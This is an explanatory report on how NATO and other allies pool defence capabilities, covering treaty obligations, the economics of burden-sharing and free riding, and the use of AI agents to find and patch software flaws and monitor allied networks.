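# Allied mutual defence using AI: shared cyberdefence, drones, classified computing and intelligence

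## What allies promise one another and what they now want to share

Mutual defence is a commitment by states to help one another if one of them is attacked. The best-known such commitment is between the members of NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, which twelve countries founded in 1949 and which now has 32 members in Europe and North America. Allies also jointly pay for, build, run or share some defence capabilities that each would otherwise hold alone or lack. For decades these were mostly radar and aircraft, but they are now starting to include artificial intelligence in four areas: software that protects computer networks, drones that carry out part of a mission by themselves, data centres allowed to run AI on secret information, and intelligence gathering. Some of these shared capabilities already work, while others have only been announced in summit declarations.

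### What the treaties oblige members to do

Under Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, and each must assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Because each ally judges what action is necessary, sending ammunition and opening its airfields appears to meet the obligation, just as sending a division does.

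Article 5 deliberately leaves allies leeway in how they respond. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025), the European governments that negotiated the treaty in the late 1940s wanted the United States to commit to sending its forces automatically. The United States refused, and the compromise obliges every ally to help but lets each decide what kind of help to give and how much. Article 11 adds to this leeway because allies carry out the treaty under their own constitutions, and in some countries parliament must approve before troops go abroad. The treaty sets no procedure for invoking Article 5, but the allies must judge in good faith that an armed attack has happened, and the victim must ask for help or accept it. A serious cyberattack can count as an armed attack, which raises difficulties covered in a later section.

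NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of the help allies gave was information, access and the use of jointly owned aircraft. On 4 October the allies agreed eight measures, among them closer intelligence-sharing, blanket clearance for military flights and access to ports and airfields. Seven of NATO's own radar aircraft were then sent to patrol American skies. According to NATO, 830 crew members from 13 countries had flown more than 360 sorties by mid-May 2002.

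Article 5 covers what happens after an attack, while Article 3 is more relevant to shared equipment. Under Article 3, allies maintain and develop their "individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack" through their own efforts and mutual aid. This gives them a broad legal basis for pooling equipment. However, the treaty doesn't specify any equipment or require allies to hand over technology, so a government can comply fully with Article 5 without sharing its best software.

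The European Union also has a mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, and on paper it is stronger than NATO's. If a member state suffers armed aggression on its territory, the others have, in the treaty text of the European Union (2020), "an obligation of aid and assistance by all the means in their power". But the clause does not affect the special defence policies of certain members, chiefly neutrality, and NATO remains the foundation of collective defence for the EU states that belong to it. The EU clause also has no detailed operational plans or military structures to support it, according to The Star's *EU to prepare blueprint for mutual assistance pact, amid NATO doubts* (2026). Only France has used it, after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

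Interest in the clause revived in 2026. On 1 March a drone struck a British base on Cyprus, which is one of four EU members outside NATO, along with Austria, Ireland and Malta. EU leaders met there in April and agreed that the European Commission should draw up a blueprint for what happens when a country invokes Article 42(7). In *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 23-24 April 2026*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Papunen and Zamponi (2026) link the discussion to doubts about whether the United States would honour Article 5, doubts that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, voiced openly. They also note that some governments were wary of any step that might seem to undermine NATO.

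### The organisations

NATO's members take decisions together in the North Atlantic Council, and most of the forces that operate under its flag belong to individual countries. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which the allies created on 1 July 2012 by merging five older bodies, handles much of the alliance's technology. It buys and tests systems, runs communications for NATO's headquarters and operations, and guards the alliance's networks around the clock. Its supervisory board has one representative from each member country and must decide basic matters such as policy and finance unanimously, so in principle any one ally can block a fundamental change in how the agency works (NATO, 2022). NCIA's *Cyber Defence* calls the agency NATO's "cyber defender", but it protects NATO's own networks, and each country is still responsible for its national ones.

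The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It rests on the UKUSA agreement on signals intelligence, which is gathered from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. According to the US National Security Agency's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), Britain and the United States signed the agreement in March 1946 and extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The partnership operates through five agencies, the best known of which are the National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ. The agreement was so secret that no Australian prime minister saw it until Gough Whitlam insisted on it in 1973, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) recounts.

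Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* describes the pact's two aims: nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and joint work, known as Pillar II, on a list of advanced technologies. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities* includes autonomy and artificial intelligence among these technologies, along with advanced cyber, undersea warfare and several others.

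The Five Eyes and AUKUS are arrangements for sharing, not mutual defence treaties. Any promise their members have made to fight for one another rests on other agreements. The countries that share the most sensitive things are a smaller group than the countries that have promised to defend each other.

### Pooling before AI

Two of NATO's older projects show what pooling looks like when it works, and they work in different ways.

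The older one is integrated air defence. In 1961 member countries assigned their air defence units to NATO's top military commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, in peacetime. The Atlantic Council credits this step with making the whole system possible. Countries mostly kept their own radars and missile batteries but connected them in a shared network under a shared command. NATO (2025) describes today's system as a network of national and NATO sensors, control centres and weapons, still under the same commander. Under NATO policy, national governments permanently transfer authority for air defence to the alliance, so they don't have to arrange the transfer during an attack. Countries with fighter jets also patrol the airspace of countries that have none.

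Participating NATO countries jointly own the radar aircraft. By the 1970s, aircraft could fly low enough to avoid detection by ground radar, so in December 1978 the allies approved the purchase of 18 modified Boeing 707s with a rotating radar dome on top, known as AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System). Fourteen still fly from Geilenkirchen in Germany, with crews from 19 countries. A single aircraft at 30,000 feet can monitor an area about the size of Poland. According to NATO's *AWACS* (2026), the participating countries have spent or committed about $13 billion since the programme began, more than any one of them could reasonably have paid alone.

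Purchases described as NATO's are very often made by only some of its members, and even this showpiece programme never included every ally. Sixteen countries are full participants. The United Kingdom takes part in a limited way and contributes aircraft with its own crews, while France keeps its own fleet and is an observer. In July 2026 a different group of eleven allies announced that they would jointly buy up to ten GlobalEye aircraft from the Swedish company Saab as replacements. The United States, a full participant in the old programme, is not among them.

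Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, describe the alliance as a framework for combining the military technology its members develop, with precision-guided munitions and helicopters among the earlier results. They expected AI to fit that framework less well. Its military usefulness is harder to predict than that of a better radar, and much of the expertise sits in information technology companies, which the usual arms makers have had to seek out as partners. When Herzog and Kunertova wrote, the United States was also spending several times as much each year on emerging technology as all of Europe together. Sixteen countries could share the cost of an aircraft that any of them could then inspect and crew, but most allies would start out as customers for the most advanced AI.

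### Models, agents and four kinds of sharing

In this report, an AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted by processing enormous amounts of text, images or other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so an ally can share a model either by handing over the weights or by keeping them and letting others send in questions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same frontier model can summarise an intelligence report, write software and look for errors in software written by others.

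An AI agent is a model with tools and a task. Ordinary software gives the model a goal, and the model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. When a model only answers questions, a person has to act on the answers, but an agent with the right permissions can change a setting or shut down a server itself. That makes agents useful for defence, but it also makes their mistakes more damaging.

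Some systems in the four areas don't use frontier models. The software that keeps a drone's camera on a moving target, for example, is usually far smaller because it has to fit on the drone. For an alliance, it is more useful to distinguish systems by what one country passes to another than by the size of the model.

In automated cyberdefence, allies share findings. Governments run much of the same commercial software, so a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) in one ministry's servers is probably present in another's. If one ally's software finds the flaw, the others want to know where it is and how to repair it. A finding is easy to copy, but an intruder who obtained it could use it against any ally that had not yet made the repair.

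Allies share autonomous drones, along with the designs and software that go into them. An ally that gives away a drone no longer has it, but it can share the AI model that steers the drone with every partner at once. The AUKUS partners put AI models that the three countries had developed together onto uncrewed vehicles to show how such vehicles might disrupt an amphibious landing, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026). In another demonstration, operators in Australia controlled a large British undersea vehicle, the Excalibur, while it was in British waters. The partners chose the conditions for these demonstrations, which don't show how well the control link would hold up against an enemy trying to cut it.

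Classified compute means data centres and chips that governments have approved for storing secret data and running AI models on it. Allies share this computing capacity, so a country that could not justify building its own facility might rent or borrow space in a common one, if it is willing to keep its secrets on machines that others run.

The last area is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting information with satellites, aircraft, drones and other sensors. Allies share the information itself, as the Five Eyes have since the 1940s. AI is used mainly in fusion, the stage when analysts combine reports from several sensors or countries into one picture. Each piece of information has a releasability marking that shows which countries may see it, and these markings determine how widely the combined picture can be shared.

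These areas overlap in practice. A drone that films a column of vehicles is collecting intelligence, and the model that detects the vehicles in the footage may need to run on a computer cleared for secret data.

### What leaders agreed at Ankara

NATO's heads of state and government met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) has six short paragraphs, mostly on the familiar subjects of Article 5, Russia, money and support for Ukraine. Its commitment on AI is one sentence: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." "Warfighting cloud" is NATO's name for the linked computing and data systems that allied forces would use in war, and "interoperable" means that different countries' systems could exchange data and work together. The later section on classified computing covers how the alliance is building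 it.

In the same paragraph, leaders say they are investing in two of the other areas, uncrewed systems and intelligence capabilities. They mention cyberdefence only as "space and cyber assets" that complement nuclear, conventional and missile defences, and they say nothing about automating cyberdefence.

The leaders announced more than $50 billion in new purchases (NATO's summary of the summit (2026) gives the figure in euros, so one of the two currencies is presumably a mistake). The summary also reports an agreement to invest over $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over the next five years, and a package of measures to speed up the adoption of new technology. NATO has not said how much of either sum will go to anything that depends on AI.

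The declaration is a political statement with few details about AI. It sets no deadline or budget for the cloud, and it doesn't identify the models, their suppliers or the countries that will be able to use them. "Adopting" could cover anything from 32 governments separately buying office assistants to one model running on shared secret data. But all 32 governments agreed to the sentence, so officials at NCIA and in defence ministries can cite it when they ask for money. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), an analysis from the Estonian research centre ICDS, says the European allies got what they chiefly wanted from the summit, a show of unity without a public quarrel with Washington. It argues that NATO still has to develop the political, military and institutional arrangements for a more European alliance.

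Past projects suggest how long it can take to get from an announcement to a working system. The first AWACS aircraft arrived in February 1982, a little over three years after the allies approved the purchase, even though the US Air Force already had the type. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), the AUKUS partners named the first signature project of Pillar II on 30 May 2026, nearly five years after AUKUS was launched, and its payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles are due for delivery from 2027. The National Law Review mentions criticism that Pillar II has progressed slowly compared with the submarines.

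The closest precedent for the warfighting cloud is probably the plan to replace AWACS with a network that links aircraft, drones, ships, satellites and ground sensors, some owned by NATO and some by its members. NATO leaders called for a successor at their 2016 Warsaw summit. Studies followed, then proposals from industry, then an acquisition strategy in 2023, and the building phase began in February 2026. There was little urgency because the deadline was always 2035, when the old aircraft approach retirement.

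## When pooling helps: the economics of shared defence

When an AWACS radar aircraft detects a low-flying bomber, the warning helps both the countries that paid for the fleet and their neighbours. Economists call this a public good, because it is hard to stop people who haven't paid from benefiting, and one more beneficiary takes little or nothing away from the others. Everyone would therefore prefer to free ride, letting somebody else pay. How badly this affects allies depends a good deal on what they are pooling.

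### Why allies buy too little defence

Two standing complaints about NATO in the early 1960s were that the United States seemed to pay more than its share and that the alliance never fielded the number of divisions its members had declared necessary. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, showed that both results would follow if every country looked after its own interests. Some people had instead attributed them to American virtue or to irresponsibility elsewhere.

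Their model has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, identical except that Big Atlantis is twice the size. Each decides how much defence to buy, and both benefit from all of it, whoever buys it. Suppose a unit of defence costs 11. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and Big Atlantis values the fourth at 12 and the fifth at 8. Little Atlantis values each unit half as much. Big Atlantis buys four units and stops. Little Atlantis now has four units for free, and it won't pay 11 for a fifth that is worth only 4 to it. Neither country buys the fifth unit, even though it is worth 12 to the two together, which is more than it costs.

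An ally acting for itself stops buying shared defence when the value it places on one more unit equals the unit's cost. The alliance as a whole does best when the combined value to all allies equals that cost, or v1 + v2 + ... + vn = c, where v1, v2 and so on are the values each ally places on one more unit and c is its cost. As long as the other allies would also have valued an extra unit, the alliance ends up with too little. The ally with the most at stake also pays a larger share of the cost than it gets of the benefit.

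In reality Little Atlantis would probably pay something, because free protection leaves it richer and it would spend part of that gain on more defence. In an all-out war it might spend the whole gain that way, and the free riding would disappear. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States kept adding strength to the same side.

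Their remedy is for allies to split the cost of each additional unit by a formula. If Big Atlantis pays two-thirds of every bill and Little Atlantis one-third, the fifth unit costs Big Atlantis about 7.3 and is worth 8 to it. It costs Little Atlantis about 3.7 and is worth 4, so both want to buy it.

Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against NATO's figures. Among 14 members in 1964, countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated). The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. But members divided the cost of NATO's common supply depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, and there the correlation was −0.54, meaning that smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income. Relative to its income, Norway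 paid about seven times as much towards them as the United States did.

The comparison is imperfect because these facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, which gave smaller members another reason to contribute. Still, it suggests that the formula for splitting the costs of NATO's warfighting cloud will matter more than appeals to fairness, which Olson and Zeckhauser thought were ineffective and probably divisive.

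### Spending that also serves the country that pays

Portugal was an awkward case in the 1964 figures. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 countries, yet it spent 7.7 per cent of its income on defence, a larger share than any other country except the United States. Portugal was trying to suppress an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO, though the extra soldiers may have strengthened the alliance too.

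Later economists, above all Todd Sandler and his co-authors, revised the theory to account for this kind of exception. In their "joint product" model, a single purchase yields both a benefit that all allies share and a benefit that only the buyer enjoys. Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, describe how Sandler's group placed weapons on a scale. At one end are deterrents such as nuclear missiles, which protect every ally if enemies believe the owner would use them to defend its allies. At the other end are weapons that limit damage to the country that owns them. The more an ally's safety depends on limiting damage, the more it has to buy for itself, whatever its size.

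Plümper and Neumayer think the alignment of allies' interests matters more than the type of weapon. Even purely protective weapons may make a country's promises to its allies more believable, because a country with good defences at home has less to lose by coming to an ally's aid.

AI systems bring individual governments many private benefits. A government that buys drones will probably station them on its own border first, and one that hosts a secure data centre gets the contracts and the trained staff. These benefits make governments more willing to pay, but they also encourage each government to spend at home. Countries negotiating a proposed joint defence bank want to be sure that they are not simply paying for one another's industries, according to *Allies Should Unite on Defence Finance* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

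Private benefits led Olson and Zeckhauser to the odd conclusion that allies who are a little suspicious of one another may end up with larger forces in total, though less well coordinated ones. This trade-off is probably worse for AI than it was for infantry. Armies that coordinate badly can still fight, but a shared picture of the battlefield is of little use if the computers that hold its parts can't exchange data.

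### How much free riding there is

A high defence budget is poor evidence that a country is paying for its allies' defence. Plümper and Neumayer note that the United States has troops in 150 countries and most of the world's aircraft carriers, so it would spend more than Denmark even if nobody were free riding. Similarly, the Atlantic Council points out that a member that sees no Russian threat to its territory and spends only 1 per cent of its income on defence may simply be buying as much as it thinks it needs.

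Plümper and Neumayer therefore looked at growth in spending between 1956 and 1988. For each smaller ally, they estimated how strongly its budget responded to growth in American spending, and to Soviet growth in excess of American growth. They counted a country as a free rider if the two responses added up to less than one. The vast majority of the smaller allies were free riders by this definition, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that the smallest allies would free-ride more than the middle-sized ones, and they did not. Geography seems to have mattered more than size. Once Plümper and Neumayer excluded Portugal as an outlier, they found that allies free-rode less if they were close to a Warsaw Pact country, and more the farther they were from Moscow.

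Kuokštytė and Kuokštis measured this effect more recently in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, using data on 27 allies up to 2021. They found that if all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1 per cent, an average member cuts its own by 0.21 to 0.31 per cent over the following 15 years. The immediate cut is only about 0.016 per cent, based on the data since 1975. Earlier studies that ignored how slowly defence budgets change misjudged both the immediate and the eventual effect.

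Free riding also varies with the type of spending. *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) splits NATO budgets from 1991 to 2022 into four categories. Free riding was greatest in equipment and least in infrastructure, where one ally's spending is a poor substitute for another's. Free riding in equipment fell after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Drones come out of equipment budgets, so free riding looks like a greater risk for them. A data centre would count as infrastructure, but allies can use one remotely, unlike a barracks, so free riding may not be as low for data centres as for other infrastructure.

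The theory that small allies free ride on large ones has weaker support outside NATO. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found that states with a small share of their alliance's total economy generally did not free ride. A summary by the Statecraft Lab (2021), the research group where Alley worked, suggests this could be because the security an alliance provides may not be much of a public good, or because members may bargain over who pays. *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, a research review published by E-International Relations, reports little consensus on whether alliances change military spending overall.

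By 2026, governments across Europe and in Canada had promised large, lasting increases in defence spending and were looking for ways to pay for them, as RUSI describes. They made these promises even though the Atlantic Council argues that conditions in 2022 were ideal for European free riding. The United States had just spent $766 billion on defence, over twice as much as all the other members combined, and President Biden had repeatedly promised to defend them. The spending increases look like the wartime exception in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, although American pressure may explain part of them.

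On balance, NATO's members free-ride moderately, and less when the danger is close. Budgets, however, are a crude measure of what an ally contributes. *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020* (Kim and Sandler, 2024) also counts foreign aid and UN peacekeeping. Budgets are an even cruder measure for AI, because an extra million dollars may do a great deal of good in one country and none in another.

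### Sum, minimum and maximum

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, so that a division adds the same amount to the common defence whichever ally provides it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that any member provides, as when each member looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount, as when a group needs only one of its members to succeed.

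Suppose three allies spend 10, 4 and 1. Their protection is 15 if it equals the sum of their contributions, 1 if it equals the smallest (the weakest link) and 10 if it equals the largest (the best shot). If the first ally gives 3 to the third, they spend 7, 4 and 4. The table shows the protection that results from this split and two others with the same total.

| Spending by the three allies | Sum | Weakest link (minimum) | Best shot (maximum) |
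|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| 7, 4, 4 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 15, 0, 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The gift makes no difference under the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, it quadruples everyone's protection, including the giver's, so even a selfish ally would want to make it. Under the best-shot rule, it leaves all three worse off, and they would do better to give everything to the leader.

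The rules also change the incentive to free-ride. In a weakest-link system, an ally that cuts its contribution below everyone else's lowers its own protection too, so it has little to gain. In a best-shot system, all but one of the allies can contribute nothing and still enjoy the result. Hirshleifer found that, compared with the sum rule, allies underprovide less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in experiments, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

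Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to the reliability and security of computer systems. When members' efforts add up, reliability depends on the member with the most to gain relative to its costs, and the rest free-ride. In a weakest-link system, it depends on the member with the least to gain relative to its costs. A larger group is more likely to include a member with high costs or little to gain, so weakest-link systems become less reliable as members join. This is a concern for an alliance of 32.

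Varian's remedy is to set a minimum standard of care and make any member that falls short pay for the damage if the system fails. NATO has no court that could make a defence ministry pay. The alliance could refuse to connect a country whose systems fall below the standard, though this would be awkward with an ally in a crisis.

### Which rule fits which capability

Shared computer networks are close to the weakest-link case. An intruder who gets into the worst-defended ministry can read whatever that ministry is allowed to read, and may be able to move on to its partners' machines. A rich ally that pays to repair a poor ally's servers is making the gift of 3 in the example. The fit is imperfect because engineers can divide a network into compartments so that a break-in at one point doesn't expose the rest. Once one ally's software has found a flaw, nobody else needs to find it, so the search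 for vulnerabilities is closer to best shot, or to a sum where different tools find different flaws. But each country has to make the repair separately, so an alliance with excellent shared tools for finding flaws could still be exposed through a member that installs the repairs late.

Developing a frontier model is close to a best-shot good. Several mediocre models can't be combined into an excellent one, but an excellent model, once trained, can serve many allies for little more than the cost of running it. By this rule, European governments would be wasting money if they built a weaker copy of what an American company already sells. The rule also implies underinvestment, which fits badly here because companies build these models mainly for commercial customers and would do so without any alliance. More seriously, the rule assumes that everyone can use the best result, but a model's owner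 can refuse access.

Drone defence depends mostly on how many drones the allies have in total. A thousand more interceptor drones, which are cheap drones built to destroy other drones in flight, add the same amount whichever ally pays for them. However, drones stored in Portugal won't help Estonia on the first night of an attack. Where drones guard a continuous border, a gap in one country's stretch lets attackers through to the next country, so defence again depends on the weakest link. Varian also warns that when defence depends on total effort, the member that cares most tends to end up doing the work, even if another member could do it more cheaply. For example, a small front-line state might pay for its own drone production line while a larger ally farther away has spare factories.

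When allies pool classified computing, their processing capacity adds up, but secrecy depends on the weakest link, because a spy needs only one careless site or one disloyal administrator with access to the common store. Allies can also exclude a member from a shared computer more easily than from the protection of an army, and a member that can lose its access has a reason to pay its share.

Intelligence collection is the hardest to classify. Extra satellites and sensors help, but each adds less once their coverage overlaps, and sometimes a single well-placed sensor picks up what matters. Governments also withhold their best material from any group with a member they think is prone to leaks, so the least trusted member can limit what everyone receives.

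Most of what allies want to pool probably falls between the pure rules. Cornes (2007) analyses two intermediate types, "weaker-link" goods, where raising the lowest contribution helps most but the others still count, and "better-shot" goods, where the highest contribution counts most. Equal burden-sharing is therefore a poor goal for AI as a whole. It makes sense to help the weakest members with network security and to let a few countries specialise in models.

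### Abandonment and entrapment

Specialising means relying on someone else. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two fears that come with this reliance, using terms he credits to Michael Mandelbaum. One is abandonment, when an ally fails to do what it promised. The other is entrapment, when an ally drags a country into a conflict over interests the country doesn't share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A government that firmly backs its ally may make it more aggressive, while one that hedges may lose its trust. Keeping a promise vague gives a government more leverage over its ally but does less to deter an enemy.

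Snyder also distinguished direct from indirect dependence. In 1984 NATO's European members depended directly on the United States because they needed its help to defend themselves. The United States depended on them only indirectly, because it wanted to keep them out of Soviet control.

A shared system changes how one ally could abandon another. An ally that supplies the model or runs the computers could slow updates or narrow access in peacetime, possibly without breaking any treaty, whereas refusing to send troops is public and happens in an emergency. Drones in an ally's own warehouse and model weights on its own machines are safer, because the supplier can't easily take them back. A shared system can also make the supplier dependent. If American forces came to rely on European sensors for their own early warning, leaving would directly hurt the United States too.

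Pooling also changes how a country can be drawn into an ally's conflict. If it shares radar data in a common picture, an ally may use the data for a strike it opposed, and the enemy may blame both countries. Pulling out during a crisis would blind its partners and reveal the split. In a doctoral dissertation on bilateral defence alliances since the Second World War, Leppo found that deeper alliances were associated with a higher likelihood of conflict. Deeper agreements may embolden allies, or countries may sign them when they already expect a fight.

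Weaker allies can have both fears at once, as Peh, Park and Paik (2026) show for South Korea in three crises between the United States and North Korea. They argue that a weaker ally in this position keeps coordinating with the stronger one while promoting peaceful alternatives and offering the adversary reasons to negotiate. That is harder if the weaker ally's sensors and computers are already part of the stronger ally's operations.

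Fear of abandonment may even help keep allies paying for defence. DiGiuseppe and a co-author found that an alliance with the United States by itself had a negligible effect on a partner's military spending, but was associated with lower spending when the United States also gave other signals of support. A shared system that reassures every ally could therefore lead some to spend less. Without that reassurance, a European government has a good reason to pay for a second-best model that it controls, even though that money would count as wasted under the best-shot rule.

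## Automated cyberdefence: finding flaws, repairing them and stopping intruders

Automated cyberdefence is software that protects computer systems with little human help. It finds and repairs flaws in programs before intruders can use them, and it watches live networks for intruders who get in anyway, repairing or isolating systems as needed. By late 2026 AI can do most of the work of finding flaws and drafting repairs, but installing the repairs on every ally's machines is much slower.

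### From a flaw to a repair

An AI agent starts by reading a program's source code, the instructions as the programmers wrote them. Older scanning tools mostly compare code with a list of known mistakes. The agent can also work out what a piece of code is meant to do and notice where it does something else, such as sending a file without checking who requested it. The agent lists each suspected flaw and explains why it might matter.

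Allies can divide up the work of checking software for flaws. For example, one country's agency could check the software in network routers while another's checks email servers. But governments would have to tell one another which software they depend on, and that information could also help an attacker. Makers of commercial software may also refuse to show outsiders their source code.

Allies would probably find more flaws by using different models and sharing the results than by all relying on one. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same code, and the three agreed on just one of 121 potential issues, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Some of this disagreement may come from false alarms, which can differ from model to model.

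Next, the agent has to show that the flaw is real. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions, warns that models can invent vulnerabilities or misjudge how serious they are. The agent therefore runs a copy of the program on an isolated machine and tries to trigger the predicted failure. If the copy fails, the agent records the steps so that a person can repeat them.

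A confirmed flaw that has no repair yet is the most sensitive information in the process. Allies can share test machines and the specialists who check the results, but they have reasons to withhold the finding itself. It could leak from any government that learns of it, and some governments keep a few flaws secret for their own intelligence agencies to use.

The agent then writes a patch to repair the flaw. It repeats the attack on a patched copy to check that the attack now fails, and runs the program's ordinary tests to check that everything else still works. Allies share patches more readily than findings, since everyone who runs the software needs them. But publishing a patch also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. CERT-EU says that attackers turn flaws into working attacks within days.

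Governments can't normally change other people's software, so an agency sends its finding and its patch privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the program. This gives them time to publish a fix before attackers hear of the flaw. Many maintainers can't keep up with the reports they receive. In April 2026 HackerOne, the largest platform that pays people to report flaws, suspended new submissions to its programme for open-source software after AI-generated reports, some genuine and some worthless, overwhelmed it. The volunteers behind cURL, a common tool for transferring data, had closed their own reward scheme in January for similar reasons. Allies could ease the load by merging duplicate reports before sending them and by lending specialists to small projects.

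CERT-EU has built a system that carries out these steps up to the maintainer's decision. Several AI agents, each specialising in one kind of flaw, explore and attack a copy of the target and record what they learn in a shared store. The system writes a patch for each confirmed flaw and can submit it for approval. CERT-EU reports that the system consistently finds exploitable flaws in software good enough for everyday use. CERT-EU used publicly available models, and it points out that a well-resourced adversary could build something similar.

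### How often the AI is right

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran an early large test called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. According to CERT-EU, they found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The organisers had planted these flaws, which made scoring easy, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than programmers' own mistakes. The systems also found 18 real flaws, which the organisers reported to the maintainers.

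A more recent test used ordinary software. In November 2026 CERT-EU and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a review of 27 software projects that they had searched for flaws with several frontier models. Mirko Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that the projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95 per cent, or about 84. By contrast, the automated testing platform XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2025, and the software's owners confirmed and resolved only 130. The comparison is rough, because owners may not have dealt with some of XBOW's reports yet.

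The 95 per cent figure measures false alarms among the issues that maintainers assessed. It doesn't show how many flaws the models missed, which a defence ministry would need to know before trusting a program with secrets. The review also tested source code rather than live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). A sound program can still be unsafe if an administrator sets it up badly, and a source code review would usually miss that.

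Two smaller cases went from discovery to repair. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on network equipment made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Its researchers directed the work and checked each finding on real systems. Attackers had apparently found at least some of these flaws before CERT Polska did. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stop the attacks it had seen.

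The Polish case also shows how pooling can work without a treaty or shared budget. Polish specialists searched for the flaws, and every other user of the same equipment can now install the fixes. Other allies may be tempted to leave the searching to Poland, though AI weakens that temptation by reducing the effort each search takes.

### Watching live networks

Some intruders will get in through unrepaired flaws or with stolen passwords. To catch them, software on a live network records events such as logins, opened files and connections to other machines. It flags events that look unusual and ranks the alarms. An AI agent can then investigate, for example by checking whether the same account has logged in from another country. If the evidence points to an intruder, the agent recommends disconnecting a machine from the network or locking an account, or does so itself if it has permission.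 Specialists then remove the intruder, restore the damaged systems and write new rules so that the software recognises the attack next time.

The ranking matters because real intrusions are rare. Suppose a ministry's network records a million events a day, and an intruder causes ten of them. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand raises about 1,010 alarms, of which 1,000 are false. At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 168 hours to clear one day's list. An AI agent can work through the list quickly, but if it isolated a machine for each alarm without investigating first, it could do more damage than the intruder. A later section discusses who may authorise an agent to isolate machines on a shared network.

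The simplest thing allies can share at this stage is an attack signature, a recognisable trace such as the address of a server that the attackers control. Software can start looking for it within seconds of receiving it, but an attacker can change the address almost as fast. Descriptions of how a group works stay useful longer because habits are harder to change. The US European Command (USEUCOM) lists such "tactics, techniques, and procedures" among the things allies exchanged at NATO's 2025 Cyber Coalition exercise. Allies can also lend specialists during a serious attack, and they can share tools. *CAFCYBERCOM showcases new AI cyber tool at NATO exercise* (Daniel, 2026) describes how, at a NATO exercise in Poland in 2025, Canada's military cyber command demonstrated an AI tool it had developed for analysis and awareness of operations.

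Victims often hesitate to share what they have found. The records that would help an ally most may contain personal data or secrets that someone has to remove first. An intruder who learns that a signature is circulating also learns that the victim has noticed. A victim may want to watch quietly for a while before telling anyone, but in that time the same intruder may be inside an ally's network.

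Delay is harmful partly because intruders often prepare for months. In December 2025 a cyberattack hit Polish power and heating facilities. InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Western intelligence services linked the attack to Turla, a group controlled by Russia's FSB security service, and that preparations had begun about nine months earlier. That is plenty of time for good monitoring to detect something and for one country to warn the others.

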